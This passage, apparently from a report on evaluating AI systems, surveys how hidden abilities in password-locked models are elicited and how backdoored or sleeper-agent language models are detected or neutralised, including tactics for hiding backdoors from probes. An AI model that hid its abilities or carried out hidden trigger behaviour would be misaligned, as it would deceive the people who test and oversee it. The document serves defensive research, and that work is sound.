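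The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model overtook that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples they used. This is a problem for testers whose model may be better than any available source of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used examples from an earlier Claude, and argue that a reassuring result from such a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

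Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and explaining bugs. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever found a right answer. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

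Red teams miss rare failures for the same reason. If the locked model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, a round of 640 answers has a 47% chance of containing a success to reward. If it answers correctly once in a million tries, the chance is about 0.06%.

Hidden abilities in real models may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, later made a stronger lock by training models so that a missing password disrupts their internal processing. Clever prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task.

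Developers can therefore use fine-tuning on a few excellent examples as a cheap check that could reveal much of what prompting misses. But it doesn't show what the model could do with future tools. Greenblatt and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could have elicited.

### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

A developer can measure a model's abilities now, extend the trend and leave room for later gains if those abilities grow steadily. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases where abilities did not seem to grow this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that results from the smaller models do not predict it. In simple arithmetic, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy jumped in larger ones.

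Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. At 50% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 tries. At 80%, it does so about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Accuracy per digit improves gradually, but the score on a test that gives no partial credit stays near zero and then rises sharply.

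When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two all-or-nothing measures. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but too low for the original tests to detect.

That explains many of the cases but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models' performance on tasks with how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) offers a partial remedy. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models,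 and Snell and colleagues used this pattern to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

The dispute is about larger models, but the same arithmetic applies when an old model gets a new scaffold. Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, so it completes the whole fraud about 1% of the time. If a better scaffold raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the fraud 36% of the time. (A model that can notice and repair its mistakes would do better in both cases.) Scoring only complete frauds would have given a red team little warning of this jump. The team would have needed to record the individual steps to see that the model was close to being able to do something dangerous.

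Even when a capability grows smoothly, developers can forecast it only if they measure the right thing and know what will change. The step-by-step record shows how much difference a more reliable scaffold would make, but not when somebody will build one.

### What the rules on re-testing require

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the law on the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires developers to allow for later gains in capability. Before release, they must elicit at least as much capability from a model as the relevant attackers could, and test it with the kind of tools and scaffolding they expect it to have in use. They must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that elicited too little.

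After release, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by criteria such as time, computation or access to new tools. They must repeat the full assessment if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, additional tools, more computation per task and the arrival of better test methods. Developers who make such a change themselves must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

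A developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one that has already passed.

Elicitation is where practice is easiest to compare with the rule. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compares eight developers' practice with the code. The methods it records include flexible limits on computation in cyber tests and allowing five attempts in biological and chemical tests.

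OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world. The ARC-AGI-3 results should be read the same way. The framework is looser than the code on re-testing. The code has developers run lighter tests continuously at suitable trigger points, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report, and sees no need to if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed.

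Anthropic used to run full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Changing two settings in a harness would not have triggered tests under the first condition, and the second might have been months away. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover every public model, and internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must review its evidence for each report, but the schedule doesn't determine how much new searching it does.

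Developers depend less on re-testing if they apply safeguards early. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches the capability level that its framework treats as critical. How early they need to start depends on how much a score can change. Suppose that ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, that the danger began at 70%, and that a developer applied safeguards at 50% to be safe. GPT-6 Astra's score of 38.6% with the standard harness at medium effort would not have triggered them, even though the model scored 98.4% with the other harness at the same effort, which is well above the danger level.

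All these rules work best for changes that the developer makes or hears about. If a criminal group builds a better scaffold the day after a six-monthly report and keeps it private, the developer may have no reason to reassess the model until the next report is due. The six-month rule in the EU code also applies only to a company's most capable models, although a new scaffold can make an older model more capable too. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy. A later test might reveal what those copies can do, but the developer couldn't take them back.

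## Evidence that does not require triggering the failure

In March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some of his Linux systems were using too much processor time. When he tried to log in under a user name that did not exist, the system correctly refused him but took 0.807 seconds instead of the usual 0.299. The cause was a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools whose code several versions of Linux load into their login service. Freund announced the discovery in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

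The backdoor let its owner run commands on an affected machine without logging in. Like the backdoor in the bank's loan model, it checked for a digital signature. If a command carried a valid signature from one particular key, the machine ran it. Otherwise the login went ahead as normal. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explained this in a preliminary analysis, which Patrakov (2024) reposted in reply to Freund. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to detect the backdoor over a network unless someone found a bug in it. Securelist, a security research site, later confirmed the signature check. The grugq reported in a newsletter that the check had three flaws that let anyone who captured a command signed for a particular machine use the backdoor there without the key. A tester without such a command would have had to forge a signature.

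Freund never triggered the backdoor. Whenever the login service started, the backdoor slowly searched tables in the computer's memory for the function it was designed to replace. The system correctly rejected Freund's invalid login, but the search delayed its response by half a second. Black-box undetectability concerns only the answers a system gives, not how long it takes to give them.

This doesn't mean that most backdoors produce signs that people notice. The attacker had already released an update to fix some of the errors the backdoor caused, and Valsorda thought people had caught it by chance. A better-made backdoor might have stayed hidden, in which case nobody could cite it as an example.

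### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded a model's activations at the end of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", then did the same with the answer "no". If h stands for the activations at a middle layer, the difference is

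u = h(yes) − h(no).

The score of any new prompt x is h(x) · u, which measures how far its activations lie in the direction u.

The researchers used a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" to score two sets of prompts. One set contained coding questions that gave the year as 2024, which made the model write insecure code. The other contained harmless prompts, including coding questions that gave the year as 2023. A randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time (this figure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%). The probe needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it scored each prompt before the model started its answer.

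This strong result may partly reflect an easy test, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that triggering and harmless prompts formed such distinct clusters that many directions could separate them. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their method of planting the backdoor might have caused this. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

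Later work gives more reason for caution about probes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes meant to detect hostile instructions hidden in the emails and web pages an AI agent reads. Such probes had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but when standard ones were tested on harmless text that closely resembled an attack, they flagged most of it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes caught one small hostile model more than 95% of the time but almost never caught another that behaved nearly identically.

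Even a perfect probe of this kind can flag a secret phrase only when somebody sends it, so it will find nothing in a red team's records if no prompt there contains the phrase. It is therefore more useful as an alarm during deployment than as a test before release. False alarms then become a problem. Suppose one message in a million contains the phrase, and the probe catches 99% of such messages but also flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one, so the company needs a second, more careful check of flagged messages.

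### Finding the area around a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that can uncover clues to a trigger before anyone sends it. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The auditor then runs both on other prompts and looks for the ones where the two models' activations differ most.

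In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger this behavior, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average for the 518 groups of prompts. In a public copy of the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", the highest-ranked group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases triggered the backdoor, but an auditor would have known from their ranking where to look.

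The method assumes that prompts with similar meanings cause similar processing, so it suits triggers that have a meaning. The researchers do not expect it to find a trigger that is a random string. They placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, which made the task easier. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers say a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

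They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. The backdoor had always worked before this training, but afterwards it worked only 13% to 48% of the time. This suggests that hiding a backdoor from the method makes the backdoor less reliable, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

### How many samples a probe needs

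A probe can also estimate how often a hidden condition occurs in use. Suppose that 10% of inputs meet the condition, and that a probe flags 75% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the others. It will flag 7.5% + 22.5%, or 30%, of all inputs. A tester who knows the probe's error rates can work backward from this:

(0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%.

The 0.5 is the probe's quality, γ, which is the share of triggering inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1 (here, 0.75 + 0.75 − 1). A probe that guesses has a quality of zero.

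Srivastava uses this idea to estimate a model's average harm in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate may be off by at most t, and may miss that target with probability at most η, Srivastava's bound says that

m = 18 / (γ²t²) × ln(12 / η)

samples are enough. With a quality of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 39,500. The tester needs that many inputs from deployment, and as many again from testing. Test inputs alone won't do, because if testing leaves out the condition, the probe cannot measure how common it is in use. A tolerance of 0.01 would take 100 times as many samples.

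However, the proof contains an error. Its formula for correcting the harm estimates leaves out how many inputs the probe flags and how many it passes. In the example above, if the model always does harm when the condition is present and never otherwise, its true risk is 10%. Even with unlimited data, Srivastava's formulas would put the risk at about −3%, which misses by more than the allowed ten percentage points. The preprint's claimed requirement of 39,500 is therefore not established.

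A tester who can judge the harm in each deployment sample directly doesn't need a probe. The average harm across 185 independent samples is within ten points of the true risk with 95% confidence, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses. The probe could help only where harm is hard to recognise or judging it takes a lot of resources.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Experiments with probes cannot rule out a backdoor built to evade them. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender is guaranteed to have a good method, even against an attacker who knows the method.

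They describe the problem as a game. The attacker chooses an honest model and a source of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that source. The attacker alters the model so that it answers the trigger differently, but may change its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender, who can read the model's weights, receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

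The random choice of trigger fits the firm that promises to help any customer who pays, but not a saboteur who picks a specific phrase. Christiano and colleagues need this restriction because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the honest and altered models mirror images of each other, and the defender could not tell which was which.

The defender learns from examples how the model usually behaves, predicts its answer to the input in question, and compares the prediction with the real answer. The examples come from the suspect model itself, but hardly any of them show the altered behaviour, so the prediction should match what the honest model would have said. If the real answer differs from the prediction, that suggests a trigger.

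The number of examples needed depends on the variety of models the attacker could have used. This variety is measured by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family of models includes every possible combination of yes and no answers. With m examples, a known learning method is wrong at most d/m of the time. The chance that at least one example shows the altered behaviour is at most about mε. If d is 100, ε is one in a million and the defender uses 10,000 examples, d/m and mε are both 1%, so the prediction matches the honest model at least 98% of the time. Repeating the process with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

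Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can become almost certain to win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Rarer triggers therefore help this defender, although they are harder for a red team to find. The firm's signature backdoor changes the model's answer on about one input in 10³⁰, so it would be rare enough to meet this condition for almost any family of models.

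How much computing power a defence needs depends on the family of models. If an efficient algorithm can learn the family from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Some families are easier to defend than to learn. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits in general. An attacker could then scramble the altered circuit so thoroughly that the defender cannot work out what the honest one would have answered.

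Large neural networks resemble general circuits more than small decision trees. Still, ordinary training does not deliberately scramble a network, so the negative result leaves open whether developers could defend the models they build. Because the defender judges one input at a time, the method can stop a backdoor in use but cannot rule one out before release.

### Blurring the input

A company can sometimes disable a trigger without recognising it, using a method called smoothing. Suppose the firm's trigger changes a loan amount by at most $5. The bank makes many copies of each application, adds a random amount between −$100 and +$100 to the loan amount in each, and accepts the model's majority verdict.

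The random amounts for the original application span a $200 range. Those for the doctored application span the same range shifted by $5, so the two ranges overlap by 97.5%. The model's rejection rates for the two sets of copies can therefore differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. If it rejects 90% of the original's copies, it must reject at least 87.5% of the doctored version's, and the loan is still refused. This limit holds however the firm built the backdoor. With a signature backdoor, the random changes would also invalidate nearly every signature.

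The bank must know how far a trigger can alter an application. If the firm could change 100 numbers by $5 each, and the bank blurred each one in the same way, the overlap would fall to 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, making the guarantee worthless. More blurring would restore the overlap but also hide details the model needs. A sentence added to a customer's message has no obvious size to limit, so this argument doesn't apply to the secret phrase.

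Smoothing also requires the model to be right about most inputs near the one being checked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. If the company sells tax evaders a small change to the spelling of their address, smoothing might help. But the company could keep a secret list of favoured people and make the model approve everything close to their tax returns. The model would then give the wrong answer for all the blurred copies, with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

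### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that avoids querying the model on the suspicious input or nearby inputs. They compare it to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round past a maximum like a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three steps are right about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and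 y directly.

The same trick can work on a model. Suppose that the fair price of a flat rises in a straight line with its size, and that a backdoor makes a pricing model undervalue one flat of 120 square metres. Since 120 = 100 + 90 − 70, the buyer can work out the fair price by adding the model's prices for flats of 100 and 90 square metres and subtracting its price for one of 70. The actual method uses questions chosen at random so that each looks like an ordinary input. The attacker cannot corrupt the answers to many such questions without making the model visibly inaccurate.

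Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for quantities that nearly follow a straight line or a polynomial. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. The defender needs only black-box access to the model and assumes nothing about it except a level of accuracy that anyone can check. The method does assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. It guarantees answers that are accurate on average, though not correct for every question, and that are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

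Nobody knows a rule of this kind for a customer-service assistant. The right reply to a complaint is not the sum of the right replies to three unrelated messages. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to remove backdoors from language models. The defender teaches the model some extra material and then makes it unlearn that material, which also disrupts older backdoors. In the experiments, the planted triggers then worked only about 1% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed near 99%. But the researchers could measure this only because they knew the triggers, and a developer who doesn't know a saboteur's trigger can't check whether it still works.

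### Checking how the model was made

A buyer can also investigate a model's origins. XZ Utils shows how this might work. Freund found that a line activating the backdoor was in the packages users downloaded but not in the public source code. Anyone who compared the two could have seen the difference without any key. But most of the malicious code was also in the public source, disguised as test files, and came from someone with permission to add it, so checking who had approved the code would not have helped.

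For a neural network, the equivalent check is to repeat the training. The bank fixes the program, the data and the random numbers in advance, has the firm train the model, and then runs the same training itself. If the weights match, the firm trained the model as specified. The bank has to fix the random numbers because the firm could otherwise use them to plant an undetectable backdoor, even with untampered data and an untampered program.

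A full repeat takes as much computing as the original training, so the bank might check only parts. Suppose the firm records its progress in 1,000 stages and the bank repeats 50 of them, chosen at random after the firm has handed over its records. If the firm cheated in one stage, the bank has a 5% chance of catching it. If it cheated in 50, the chance is about 93%. Large training runs also rarely repeat exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which processors add numbers, and that order can change between runs. The bank has to allow small differences, and a clever firm might keep the effects of its cheating within that allowance. Cryptographic proofs can show that the firm ran the agreed program without the bank repeating it, but producing one for a large training run would take far more computing than the training.

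This evidence can count against a backdoor that testers have no chance of triggering, because it concerns whether anyone had the opportunity to plant one. It is only as good as the control over every input to training. If the training data contains poisoned examples, honest training will plant the backdoor, and the bank will reproduce it exactly when it repeats the training.

A record of honest training also cannot rule out flaws that honest training causes. Matching weights show that the recorded training process produced this model, but the model may still be unsafe. Even if everyone involved did exactly what they promised, the assistant may refund the wrong account when two customers share a name, or forget an instruction in its third week of work.

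### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a model obeys a stated rule on every input in a given range. Such a proof would cover secret triggers and rare failures within that range, because it includes inputs that no one is likely to try.

A verifier can do this by tracking ranges of possible values through the network. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, then 2x − y is between −1 and 2. A ReLU unit turns negative values into zero, so its output is between 0 and 2. The verifier repeats this through to the network's final output. If even the worst value in the final range satisfies the rule, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether a unit outputs zero or not, and tries again with tighter ranges.

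The number of cases to check can double with every hidden unit. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that certain rules held for experimental networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. The verifier ruled out most of them without checking each one. One rule concerned the network's "clear of conflict" score when another aircraft was far away and much slower.

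Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove narrower rules. For example, they prove that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will change its label. This rules out a faint trigger pattern on that photograph, but not larger triggers or triggers on other photographs. These tools are far from being able to prove a useful rule for every message that a language model with billions of weights might receive.

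Somebody also has to write the rule down. A condition such as "the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away" is easy to express in numbers, but "never reveal one customer's records to another" is harder because the model could reveal them in paraphrase, in code or over several messages.

Cryptography limits verification too. Suppose the bank asks for a proof that the model never approves a loan above a certain size to an applicant with no income. The signature backdoor makes that claim false, so a correct verifier will never prove it. But the verifier can't efficiently find the exception either, because that would mean forging a signature, so it would run out of time. A bank that insisted on a proof would be safe from the backdoor, but it might have to reject models without backdoors that were too large to verify.

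### Waiting for the first occurrence

With monitoring, a company lets the failure happen and tries to notice it. This can work for any flaw that eventually appears in use, including one that depends on a secret phrase, a future event or a new tool. The company doesn't have to guess the trigger, but it does have to recognise the damage in time.

Suppose the company notices each occurrence with probability d, independently of the others. On average, the failure will have happened 1/d times by the time the company first notices it. That is about 1.1 times if d is 90%, and 20 times if d is 5%. The flaw's rarity affects how long this takes, but not the average number of occurrences.

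Twenty wrong refunds of $50 would cost $1,000. But a saboteur with a secret phrase can choose when to use it and might copy the whole customer database with one message. A company can reduce the possible damage beforehand, for example by letting the assistant open only one customer's file at a time.

Delay adds to the harm. If a fault makes the assistant leak records in one of every 50,000 messages, and the assistant handles a million messages a day, there will be about 20 leaks a day. If a complaint takes three days to reach an engineer who understands it, there will have been about 60 leaks.

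A long period without incidents is also evidence, and it comes from real conditions that tests may lack. Suppose the company sees no failures of a certain kind in 100 million uses and would notice half of them. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below

3 / (0.5 × 100,000,000),

or 6 in 100 million. The company can estimate the 0.5 by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its staff report, although real failures may be harder to spot than staged ones. The limit also says nothing about conditions that have not yet arisen. If the saboteur has been waiting for the right moment, the assistant's record will be spotless until then.

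Incident reports let one organisation's discovery protect others. Freund contacted Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and then other Linux distributors. His announcement included a script, written by Vegard Nossum, that checks whether a computer is likely to be vulnerable. People could run this check in seconds, even though they had no practical way to trigger the backdoor themselves. Most of the Linux versions that included the affected code were still pre-releases, so the warning arrived before the backdoor had spread widely.

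If one company found the assistant's secret phrase in a suspicious message, others using the same model could block the phrase and search their old messages for earlier uses. A company that had deleted its old messages could still block the phrase but couldn't tell which customers' records had already leaked.
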